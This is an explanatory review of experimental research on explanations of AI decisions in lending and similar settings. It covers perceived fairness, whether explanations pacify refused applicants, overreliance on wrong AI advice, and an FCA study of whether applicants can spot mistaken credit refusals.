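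People's ratings of overall fairness followed procedural fairness more closely than informational fairness. On the seven-point scales used for all three ratings, a one-point difference in procedural fairness went with a 0.87-point difference in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. These figures are correlations between answers that the same people gave within a few minutes, so they can't show which opinion led to which. Explanations mainly affected informational fairness, the rating less closely tied to overall fairness.

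Yurrita and colleagues expected explanations to change how much an appeal mattered, because people who know how a process works have more to question. They found no sign of this. An appeal also didn't make people feel that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's ability to express views rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, but stayed clearly negative.

### Five refusals from five banks

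Participants in these experiments judged decisions about other people. *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024) instead asked 138 people to imagine that they had applied for a home loan at five banks and been rejected by an AI system at each one. Just over half of them had applied for a bank loan in real life.

Each participant read five rejection letters in random order, identical except for a few words. One gave no reason. Two gave a minimal feature-importance explanation, either "insufficient bank balance" or "insufficient monthly income". The other two gave actionable advice: the applicant would have a higher chance of approval with either 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan request.

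| Rating (1 to 5) | No reason | Feature importance | Actionable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Informational fairness | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Procedural fairness | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

Naming one feature raised the perceived fairness of the decision by almost a point. Actionable advice added about another third of a point, but had little further effect on procedural fairness. Even so, people rated explained refusals only around the middle of the scale. They found the suggestion to borrow less easier to act on than the suggestion to earn more, but liked the bank slightly less for making it, perhaps because they imagined needing the whole sum.

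The design probably enlarged these effects. Someone who has just read four letters that give reasons is likely to be annoyed by a fifth that gives none, and Binns and colleagues had already found that comparison brings out differences that otherwise hardly show. Langer and Valera cite earlier experiments in which explanations had no effect on the people affected by a decision, or made their reactions worse. But their own results are in line with work summarised in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

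The five letters used imaginary banks and invented reasons. No model had produced the decisions, so the explanations could be neither faithful nor unfaithful. Ratings still rose, because participants could judge only the wording.

### Respect or pacification?

Such results can be read favourably. A lender that gives reasons treats applicants as people who are owed them, and applicants are right to value that. Reasons also let applicants inspect the process, and if it turns out to be sound, they have good reason to trust it more and rate it higher. Binns and colleagues describe roughly this theory behind the legal right to an explanation, in which adequate information allows people to judge the procedure and then the outcome.

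On the unfavourable reading, explanations calm applicants whatever the merits of the decision, because applicants respond to being given a reason and pay little attention to whether it is a good one. Organisations would benefit from this. Langer and Valera advise them that explanations can soften negative reactions to a refusal and may help preserve the organisation's image. Binns and colleagues warn against styles of explanation that inflate people's sense of justice by exploiting cognitive biases.

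In *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020) compared explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of what it is for, and found evidence that explanations can pacify people. In one experiment, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, people took a visual perception test and then unexpectedly had to answer extra questions. Some got no explanation, some read that the questions served the researchers' scientific aims, and the rest read that the researchers had singled them out to take further advantage of their labour without paying them more. People preferred the scientific explanation to the exploitative one, but found even the exploitative one more satisfying than none.

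That result fits the pacification reading well, but it doesn't rule out the other. People may have valued the candour of an admission of unfair treatment while still resenting the treatment. Participants were rating their satisfaction with the explanation, and they could be satisfied with it without accepting what had happened to them. The stakes were also only a few extra questions, much lower than those of a refused mortgage.

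In another of the experiments, all participants learned the purpose of the extra work. Those who also learned how the algorithm had selected them found this no fairer or more satisfying than those who learned only the purpose. Ratings were lower when the researchers added that the selection came from "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". As the abstract of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* points out, an algorithm with a fair goal may still use unfair means. People who are content with the goal may therefore be overlooking unfairness in how the algorithm pursues it.

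People did care about how the algorithm worked when they could use the information. In a further experiment, some participants who failed the perception test could take it again. Among them, those told where they had gone wrong were more satisfied with the explanation than those given a general statement of purpose, and more of them retook the test. Participants who had no second chance were equally satisfied with either explanation. This suggests that people accept an empty explanation more readily when they think they can't change the outcome, as many refused applicants probably do.

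### What happens to ratings when the decision is wrong

If explanations produce warranted trust, people should rate a decision as less fair when its explanation exposes a fault. Joan should think her refusal less fair after reading that the missed payment, which wasn't hers, counted most. If explanations merely pacify people, she should think it fairer.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can lower fairness ratings. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it used a different standard of fairness from their own. Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a more direct test, in which researchers would build a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one and explain both. For the untrustworthy system, more explanation should ideally raise informational fairness and lower trust.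 Their own experiment had only one system, so it couldn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

John-Mathews had already run a similar test, reported in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021). In June 2020, 800 people imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan. The applicant details they were given came from a real woman in a German credit dataset, chosen because a model refused her but would have accepted her as a man. The algorithm used gender as a feature for half the participants but not for the other half. Within each half, a quarter received no explanation, and the others received one of three types: a feature-importance chart, a table of points for each feature, or two counterfactual explanations.

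People who saw the chart rated the decision as less fair and less trustworthy when it was sexist, and John-Mathews counts the difference as statistically significant. The averages in the paper don't fit the scale it describes, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size. The points table hardly changed the ratings, although it raised the share of people who wrote a critical comment from 35% to 51%. The small change in ratings may have been reasonable. The table gave women two points fewer than men, but the applicant had missed the threshold by about ten, so people could well conclude that gender had not decided the outcome.

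Among people shown counterfactual explanations, about 38% wrote critical comments whether or not the decision was sexist. The study's design made this likely, because John-Mathews generated counterfactuals only for features that an applicant can change, so both groups read the same two sentences about the size and length of the loan. But lenders who use counterfactuals to show applicants how to get a different decision would also leave out gender, because applicants can't change it.

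The counterfactuals also seem to have reduced criticism from people who had reason to complain. Among those who faced the sexist decision, 38% of people who received counterfactuals wrote a critical comment, compared with 55% of those who received no explanation. Fewer also wished to contest the decision (37% compared with 58%), though that difference could be due to chance. The two groups gave almost the same fairness ratings, so the counterfactuals didn't persuade people that the refusal was fair. The reduced criticism is more surprising because one of the counterfactuals was absurd. Someone asking for €1,500 read that the bank would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000.

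Reactions to the sexist decision also depended on education. Among people with higher education who saw the chart or the points table, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the other decision. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. The less educated group more often criticised the decision in general terms, for example as arbitrary or inhuman, and less often used details from the explanation. The explanations exposed discrimination mainly to the more educated group, so an average across both groups would overstate how well they worked for the less educated one.

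### Whether explained refusals draw fewer complaints

People who say in a survey that they would contest a decision don't have to act on it. Tomaino and colleagues counted what customers did in a field experiment with an e-commerce company. The company used an algorithm to block purchases when it judged that buyers had too little money in their accounts. In its standard message, the company attributed the block to unspecified "customer-related issues". For every seventh of 16,399 blocked purchases, it added a sentence saying that it blocked such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers".

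Every customer who received only the standard message contacted customer support. Those who also received the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, and support staff closed their enquiries almost two hours sooner on average. The sentence did not mention the money in the customer's account or how to unblock the purchase. According to the 2022 revision of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, explanations of this kind leave out information that might help customers reverse a refusal. The sentence therefore probably did not reduce enquiries by answering customers' questions.

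This result reflects what customers actually did and supports the pacification reading, but the effect was small. More than nine in ten customers still got in touch. Those who received the extra sentence were also no less likely to complete their purchases, so on average staying silent doesn't seem to have harmed them. INSEAD Knowledge presents the finding as good for both customers and the company, but concedes that it might offer less forthcoming firms a "transparency workaround".

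A fall in complaints is harmless, or even welcome, if the people who stop complaining had no case, but harmful if they did. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to count real complaints about both correct and mistaken decisions, with and without an explanation. The field experiment compared two messages but did not compare mistaken blocks with correct ones. John-Mathews varied whether the decision was discriminatory, but recorded only comments and wishes. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should reduce complaints from people the system refused correctly and increase them from people in Joan's position.

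John-Mathews argues that pacifying explanations can spread without anybody intending it. Developers increasingly test explanations on users and keep the version people like best. A company that chose its letters this way would pick the one that drew the least criticism, which in the 2020 experiment was the counterfactual explanation that hid the sexism. John-Mathews suggests two remedies. Regulators could define what an explanation must contain and have experts check for discrimination independently of what users think. Or developers could show people each explanation with a deliberately unfair decision, and keep it only if they notice the unfairness. The second remedy would require testers from many backgrounds, since testing only graduates would overstate how well an explanation exposes unfairness to everybody else.

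## Do explanations stop people from following wrong AI advice?

When an applicant complains about a refusal, the reviewer can usually see the AI system's result. If Joan asks the bank to reconsider her case, the reviewer will see that she scored 30 points and needed 35. A reviewer who accepts that score without checking it will refuse her again. Even if Joan understands the decision well, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer notices that the system is wrong.

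Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Lay people are also prone to it when they take advice directly from an AI system, for example when a refused applicant asks a chatbot whether it is worth appealing. Many developers hoped explanations would prevent overreliance, since someone who can see the reasons for advice should be able to tell when those reasons are bad.

### Two error rates

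*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes measuring how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice. An invented example shows why one figure isn't enough. A reviewer decides 100 loan applications with help from a system that gives correct advice on 80 and wrong advice on 20. The reviewer can only approve or refuse each application, so overriding wrong advice always produces the right decision.

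| The AI system is | The reviewer | The decision is | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | follows | right | 68 | 76 |
| Right | overrides | wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | overrides | right | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | follows (overreliance) | wrong | 10 | 14 |

With explanations, the reviewer gets 82 decisions right instead of 78, but overreliance rises from 10 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong to 14. The reviewer agrees with the system more often, which raises overall accuracy because the system is usually right. However, an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses is now less likely to have the mistake corrected. The problem grows as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who never overrides it will be 95% accurate and correct none of its mistakes.

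*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a result that only just reached statistical significance. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher odds of a correct decision therefore don't show that the explanations helped people catch mistakes.

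### The early disappointment

The first large experiments gave little support to the developers' hopes. Bansal and colleagues published one in 2021 with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation of each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews this period, points out that even where explanations improved accuracy, they may only have convinced people to trust the system blindly.

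Researchers have offered two explanations for why this happens. One is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and stop thinking, which suggests that explanations will generally make overreliance worse. The other is that people weigh whether checking the advice is worth the effort and often decide it isn't. In that case, explanations could reduce overreliance if they make checking easier.

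### Explanations that answer the user's own reasoning

Explanations might fail partly because they ignore what the user was already thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compare the AI system's choice with the one a person would probably have made.

Their 628 participants, all American adults recruited online, chose the best of seven forms of exercise for each of several fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI system recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. In a contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which builds muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers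 predicted what people would choose using a model they had trained on other lay people's unaided answers.

Participants completed 14 tasks with the AI system, which the researchers had set to be right about 71% of the time. They also answered five questions without help before the tasks and five after, to test whether they had learned anything about choosing exercises.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrastive explanation |
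|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during the 14 tasks | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Correct answers afterwards, without help | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| Gave the AI system's answer when it was wrong | – | 58% | 58% |

People who saw contrastive explanations did better on their own afterwards than people who saw ordinary ones, but they followed wrong advice just as often. When the advice was wrong, participants with AI support chose the correct exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it.

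That last comparison is a better guide to the harm than the 58% figure, because the wrong suggestions were exercises that lay people tend to favour, and some participants would have picked them anyway. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

When the AI system was wrong, the contrastive explanations compared its choice with another wrong answer that lay people were less likely to pick. A participant could therefore understand the comparison, agree with it and still choose the wrong exercise.

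Another group had to choose an exercise before seeing any advice. Earlier experiments had found that people who commit themselves first are less likely to follow wrong advice, but this group followed it 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations cancelled the benefit because they contained direct arguments against the choice the participant had just made. A bank might ask its reviewers to form their own view of a file before they see the system's score. This experiment suggests that an explanation directed against the reviewer's view could undo the benefit of that precaution.

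### More scrutiny and more trust

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explanations can have opposing effects at the same time. In March 2025, the researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half the participants saw a feature-importance explanation with the AI system's answer. The system was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. They never told participants which answers were correct.

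Matschak and colleagues counted how often people changed their answers after seeing the advice. On average, each participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times. The advice therefore left people with slightly fewer correct answers than if they had ignored it.

After the tasks, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI system was, and how responsible it was for the results. The researchers then used a statistical model to relate these ratings to the harmful changes of mind. Among people who rated its competence and responsibility similarly, those who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful changes (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with more harmful changes. These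 indirect links added up to +0.428, so overall, people who found the system more transparent tended to make more harmful changes (a total coefficient of +0.173).

The link with responsibility matters especially for appeals, because organisations appoint reviewers to take responsibility for decisions. A reviewer who sees a clear set of reasons could feel that the system has already taken that responsibility.

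The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation. The other links are correlations, and participants gave their ratings after finishing the tasks, so some may have rated the system as competent because they had already adopted its answers. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The experiment suggests a plausible reason why benefits and harms might offset each other, but it doesn't establish that explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

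### What the meta-analyses measured

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled results from 27 articles, which should give a steadier answer than any single experiment. People who received AI advice with an explanation performed about half a standard deviation better than people with no help. But they performed only 0.09 of a standard deviation better than people who received advice without an explanation, based on data from 7,706 participants.

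Even that may overstate the benefit, because the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature-importance explanations brought a small gain (0.11) and counterfactual explanations brought none (−0.02), though the difference between them could be due to chance.

Haag measured how many decisions people got right, which can hide overreliance. An average gain near zero could mean that explanations changed nobody's behaviour, but it could equally mean that people followed more good advice and more bad advice, with the effects nearly cancelling out.

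An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), used a tougher comparison. It found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 on a similar scale. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only ten of the 74 studies behind that result had told participants the correct answer after each case.

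That feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI system together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). They tended to do better when the person got both (0.3), although the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who learns the right answer each time can find out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

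Reviewers of credit decisions seldom get this kind of feedback. If a bank wrongly refuses Joan a loan and the reviewer upholds the refusal, the bank will never find out that she would have repaid it.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when no one asks for them. These reasons support the answer but may not describe how the model produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses using real AI products and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

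Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources worked better because they made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones, though the increase for correct answers was smaller than with explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none.

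The contradictions helped because readers could spot them without knowing anything about the subject. A model that writes more consistently would remove this safeguard, even though its answers could be just as wrong.

Written explanations may be particularly persuasive to people with no experience of AI. In an experiment described in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI system's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to it 40.2% of the time across all types of explanation, but 73.3% of the time when the explanation was a text. People with experience switched less often overall (32.3%), but did so 59.0% of the time when the explanation was a bar chart. The researchers did not test these differences statistically.

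Organisations are also likely to use language models to put technical explanations into plain words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested this in seven scenarios, each with a different kind of chart explaining an AI system's output. The added text raised people's self-rated understanding in all seven scenarios and their trust in the system in six. It had no clear effect on trust in the seventh, which was about predicting jobs. The study measured only perceptions, so it doesn't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

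Professional experience may not protect people much from wrong AI advice. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington on 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The evaluators made worse decisions with an AI system that explained its reasoning than with one that only gave a recommendation.

### Explanations that nobody opens

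Most of these experiments showed participants the explanation, but at work people can often choose not to look at it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied that choice by asking people to act as loan officers for a private American lender. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they decided how to allocate a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI system and the other rated high risk.

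About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. People who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they had read that it might involve race and gender. In one version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about ten percentage points more likely than others to skip it. This gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants do not seem to have skipped the explanation to avoid extra reading.

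When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. The usual measure of overreliance would not capture this benefit, because it counts advice as wrong only when the prediction is inaccurate. Someone refused a loan because of her sex has grounds for complaint even if the prediction was accurate.

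A second experiment is closer to what happens on appeal. An AI system had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would tell them whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had good reason to distrust the rating if it was based on the gap.

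Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers walked them through the logic, and then by 23.7%. Reviewers of appeals are often in the same position, because the applicant supplies a fact that the system did not have. If Joan proves that the missed payment was somebody else's, the reviewer needs the explanation to find out whether the payment affected the decision. Chan's result suggests that many reviewers wouldn't think to check the explanation.

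### When checking is cheaper than trusting

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues treated overreliance as a choice that depends on the effort and benefits of checking the AI's advice. According to the summary of their five studies in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more often when good performance earned a higher reward.

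An explanation can make an answer easier to check, as a drawn route does for a maze. If someone only tells you that the left-hand exit is the right one, you have to solve the maze to be sure. If they draw the route, you can follow it and see whether it runs through a wall. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, since readers could open a link and compare it with the answer. The explanations for pilates offered no such check, so participants still needed to know about exercise to judge whether pilates was the best choice for Natalie.

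The form of the explanation would greatly affect how long Joan's reviewer takes to find the error. If a feature-importance explanation lists the missed payment first, the reviewer can check that entry against the account records in a few minutes. The counterfactual explanation about income would help the reviewer locate the error no more than it helped Joan, so the reviewer would have to go through the whole file.

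Organisations can also give reviewers more reason to check AI advice. In a field experiment covered by ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This supports changing how people are told to use AI advice, whatever explanation comes with it.

No single explanation design is likely to suit every reviewer. Cau and Spano (2025) studied cases where an AI system was wrong and had low confidence in its answer. Explanations of the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do, even though they might be expected to check the advice more carefully.

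Some advice is hard to check even when it is well explained. A reviewer can check whether a loan applicant missed a payment, but can't tell for certain from the file whether she would repay the loan. Explanations therefore do more to protect applicants whose records contain a false entry than applicants whose records are accurate but whom the system has misjudged.

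## Can people given an explanation tell that a decision is wrong?

An applicant has to suspect a mistake before she can ask a reviewer to correct it. She can check a false entry, like Joan's missed payment, against what she knows about herself. If the system has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate information, she has to judge whether a sensible lender would have refused her.

The most direct test of whether explanations help comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, February 2025) reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults judged five credit card decisions, three of which were wrong.

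### Five decisions and four explanations

Participants played the applicant. For each decision, they saw a profile and a letter from the lender with the outcome and an explanation. The researchers told them to treat the profile as the truth about themselves. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say that they didn't know. They earned money for every correct answer, and they knew that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes.

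The algorithm was a small decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers trained it on the FCA's credit file data to predict who would miss a payment in the next twelve months. They then made up five applicants.

| Decision | Applicant | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Income £40,000, no debts in collection, no late payments | Nothing |
| Refused | Income £21,117, four debts in collection, using 96% of credit limit | Nothing |
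| Refused | Income £40,000, no debts in collection | The algorithm used a false entry showing one debt in collection |
| Refused | Income £180,000, one debt in collection, no late payments | The algorithm looked only at the debt |
| Refused | Income £280,000, one late payment, using 80% of credit limit | The algorithm ignored income |

Each participant's five letters all used the same kind of explanation, chosen at random from four. The data list showed all six features the algorithm could have used, with the average for past applicants and the source of each figure, but nothing about how the algorithm worked. The feature-importance explanation showed only the features that had counted in that decision, with how much each had counted and in which direction. The combined explanation added the averages and sources for those features. The fourth kind was the combined explanation plus the exact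 rule the algorithm had applied.

One column of the table shows the percentage of people given the data list who judged each decision correctly. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower each other group scored.

| Decision | Data list | Feature importance | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
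| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Only the debt counted | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Income ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

People given the data list did best overall, although they learned least about the algorithm. The other explanations didn't reliably change how people judged the correct decisions, and those without the rule helped slightly with the false entry. The other explanations did the most harm when the algorithm used accurate information badly.

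Belton and colleagues isolated the effect of the rule by giving two groups the same combined explanation, one with the rule and one without. Including the rule lowered the share of people who correctly challenged the decision by 2 percentage points for the false entry, 12 for the refusal over a single debt, and 5 for the refusal that ignored income.

The explanations did improve one measure of understanding. Participants were asked which change to a profile would most likely get an application accepted, and the right answer was fewer debts in collection. Of those given the data list, 67% chose it, and the other groups scored 16 to 18 percentage points higher. The gap is unsurprising, because the data list didn't show how important each feature was. But the groups that were best at identifying the most important feature were also the worst at noticing when the algorithm gave it too much weight.

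Seeing the rule also seems to have made people less likely to realise that staff were involved in the decision. Every letter included a statement that the algorithm didn't decide alone and only helped staff find risky applications. When asked about this, 46% of people given the data list answered correctly, compared with about a third of those who saw the rule. Some may have taken the rule's closing words, "then Reject the application", to mean that the algorithm made the decision.

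### One debt against an income of £180,000

The applicant on £180,000 shows how a rule can change the question people ask. They had one debt in collection from the past two years. Everything else looked good, with no late payments, all existing credit paid off, and only 11% of the credit limit in use.

Participants who received the data list saw all of this in the letter, including the income of £180,000 next to the average of £43,166 for past applicants. They could hardly avoid asking whether a single debt should outweigh the rest, and 77% challenged the refusal.

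Participants given the rule saw one row of data, about the debt, and below it the rule itself, which rejected any application with more than 0.5 debts in collection. The applicant had one, so the rule led to a refusal. Working this out confirms only that the lender followed its own rule. To judge whether the rule is sensible, a reader has to go back to the profile, find the income and decide that it should have counted. Only 59% of this group challenged the refusal.

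The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters, and this one is identical to the letter sent to the applicant with the false entry. In that case 93% of people challenged the decision, because their profile showed no debt in collection. The same explanation therefore appeared in an easy case and a hard one, and readers could tell the two apart only by using facts they had from elsewhere.

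### Two hypotheses about why the rule did harm

Belton and colleagues suggest that people find simple errors more easily when they have less to read. For the applicant with the false entry, the feature-importance letter had one row and the data list had six, so the wrong figure stood out more in the letter. This could explain the small gain on that decision, but not the losses on the refusal over a single debt, where the data list was again the longest table and its readers did best.

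Their other hypothesis is that information about the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender applied it, when they should ask whether it is sound. One result supports this. Both groups saw the same row of data about the debt, but the group that also saw the rule was 12 points less likely to challenge the decision.

The hypothesis is a less certain explanation for the other losses, because the data list differed from the rest in more than one way. Its letter included the applicant's income, which the other letters left out whenever the algorithm hadn't used it. It also warned that the algorithm didn't always consider everything in the table, a strong hint when the error was that it had ignored something. The 11-point and 15-point losses on the refusal that ignored income could therefore reflect what the other letters omitted, rather than harm from learning about the algorithm's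 logic. A letter with all six features and the rule would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the researchers didn't test one.

People may also read more into a short list of features than it contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that lay people misinterpret explanations by filling in details that the explanations don't specify. Counterfactual explanations and diagrams of the whole model were harder for participants to understand than other explanations, but also less likely to mislead them. Someone who reads that four features counted in a decision could easily conclude that only those four should count.

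### Did people with the data list simply challenge more?

Because three of the four refusals were wrong, someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading any of the letters would have scored 80%, almost as high as the average for people with the data list. The people with the list might have done well just because it made them more willing to object.

People with the data list did not challenge refusals indiscriminately. When the refusal was correct, 94% of them recognised it as correct, and the other groups were within about a point of that.

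But the correct refusal was a very easy case. The applicant had four debts in collection, a late payment, a low income and a credit card close to its limit, so even a reader strongly inclined to object would probably have accepted the refusal. The data list could still have made people more likely to challenge doubtful refusals, including correct ones. The experiment couldn't test this because it included no correct refusal that was doubtful. This matters to a lender choosing between letters, since a letter that prompts more objections to mistakes may also prompt more hopeless appeals.

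### Challenging for the right reason

The letters told applicants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason. Participants who challenged a decision then chose their reason from a list, and the FCA annex shows how many identified the actual error.

| Error | Data list | Feature importance | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | 69% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
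| Only the debt counted | 19% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Income ignored | 61% | 41% | 45% | 44% |

These percentages cover only the people who had rightly challenged each decision. Multiplying them by the share of each group who did so gives the share who both challenged the decision and knew why it was wrong. For the false entry, that is about 64% of people with the data list and 73% to 76% of the others. Explaining the algorithm's logic therefore raised this share by about ten percentage points for false entries, a much larger benefit than the main results suggest. Many people with the data list sensed that the refusal was wrong but blamed the algorithm's reasoning instead of the false figure.

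This part of the experiment is closest to Joan's case. It suggests that she would be more likely to ask the bank to correct the missed payment, and not just complain that the refusal was unreasonable, if she got a feature-importance explanation rather than a list of data.

When the algorithm had ignored income, the data list had an even larger advantage. About 31% of the people who read it both challenged the decision and gave the right reason, compared with 14% to 17% of the other groups. The low figures for the refusal over a single debt are less informative, because most people who challenged that decision said the algorithm had failed to consider something important. That is close to the official answer, that it had relied too much on one thing, and a reviewer would probably understand either complaint.

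### How far to trust the result

The false entry was the only error that participants could verify. The other two decisions were "wrong" in the sense that the algorithm's answer differed from the researchers' prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicants were invented, so there was no repayment record to test that prediction. A lender might defend refusing anyone with a recent debt in collection, even someone earning £180,000 a year, and Belton and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders consider more than the risk of a missed payment. The experiment shows that a stated rule made people less likely to question these refusals. It shows that the rule made their judgment worse only if we accept the researchers' view of the right answer.

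So the largest losses come from the cases where the right answer is most debatable, while explanations were no worse than the data list, and often better, in cases where the right answer was indisputable.

Participants also had advantages that real applicants lack. They were shown the true facts, which nobody disputed, whereas Joan would have to remember two years of payments or find her own records. They could challenge a decision with one click and might earn money by doing so, while a real applicant has to spend time on an appeal that may fail. So the rate at which participants caught the false entry, 92% or more, is probably close to the best that lenders could hope for.

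The algorithm's simplicity also matters. Its rule for the £180,000 applicant had a single condition, which anyone could check in seconds. A credit model with hundreds of interacting variables has no such rule to show applicants, so they might never face this temptation. None of the decisions depended on a feature that the lender shouldn't have used, such as gender, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people spot discrimination. John-Mathews's 2020 experiment and Chan's 2026 experiment suggest that explanations can help when they name the feature.

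The experiment also had no group that received a refusal without an explanation, so we can't say whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Belton and colleagues thought they would learn little from asking people to judge a decision without any information about it. The data list, which served as the comparison, was already more than many refused applicants receive. It must have helped with the false entry, since participants could not have compared the lender's figures with the profile without seeing them. For the other errors, participants might have done just as well with a bare refusal and a careful look at their own income.

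### A visible formula and a strange apartment

The earlier paper *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) did compare people who could see how a model worked with people who saw only its output. In its experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

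Seeing a formula with just two features improved people's measured understanding of the model, because they could better predict its prices for new apartments, but it didn't help them notice the model's mistakes. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

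This happened in three of the four experiments. In the exception, participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the researchers showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved everybody's estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. They suggest hiding such details until someone asks for them, and warning users when a case is unusual.

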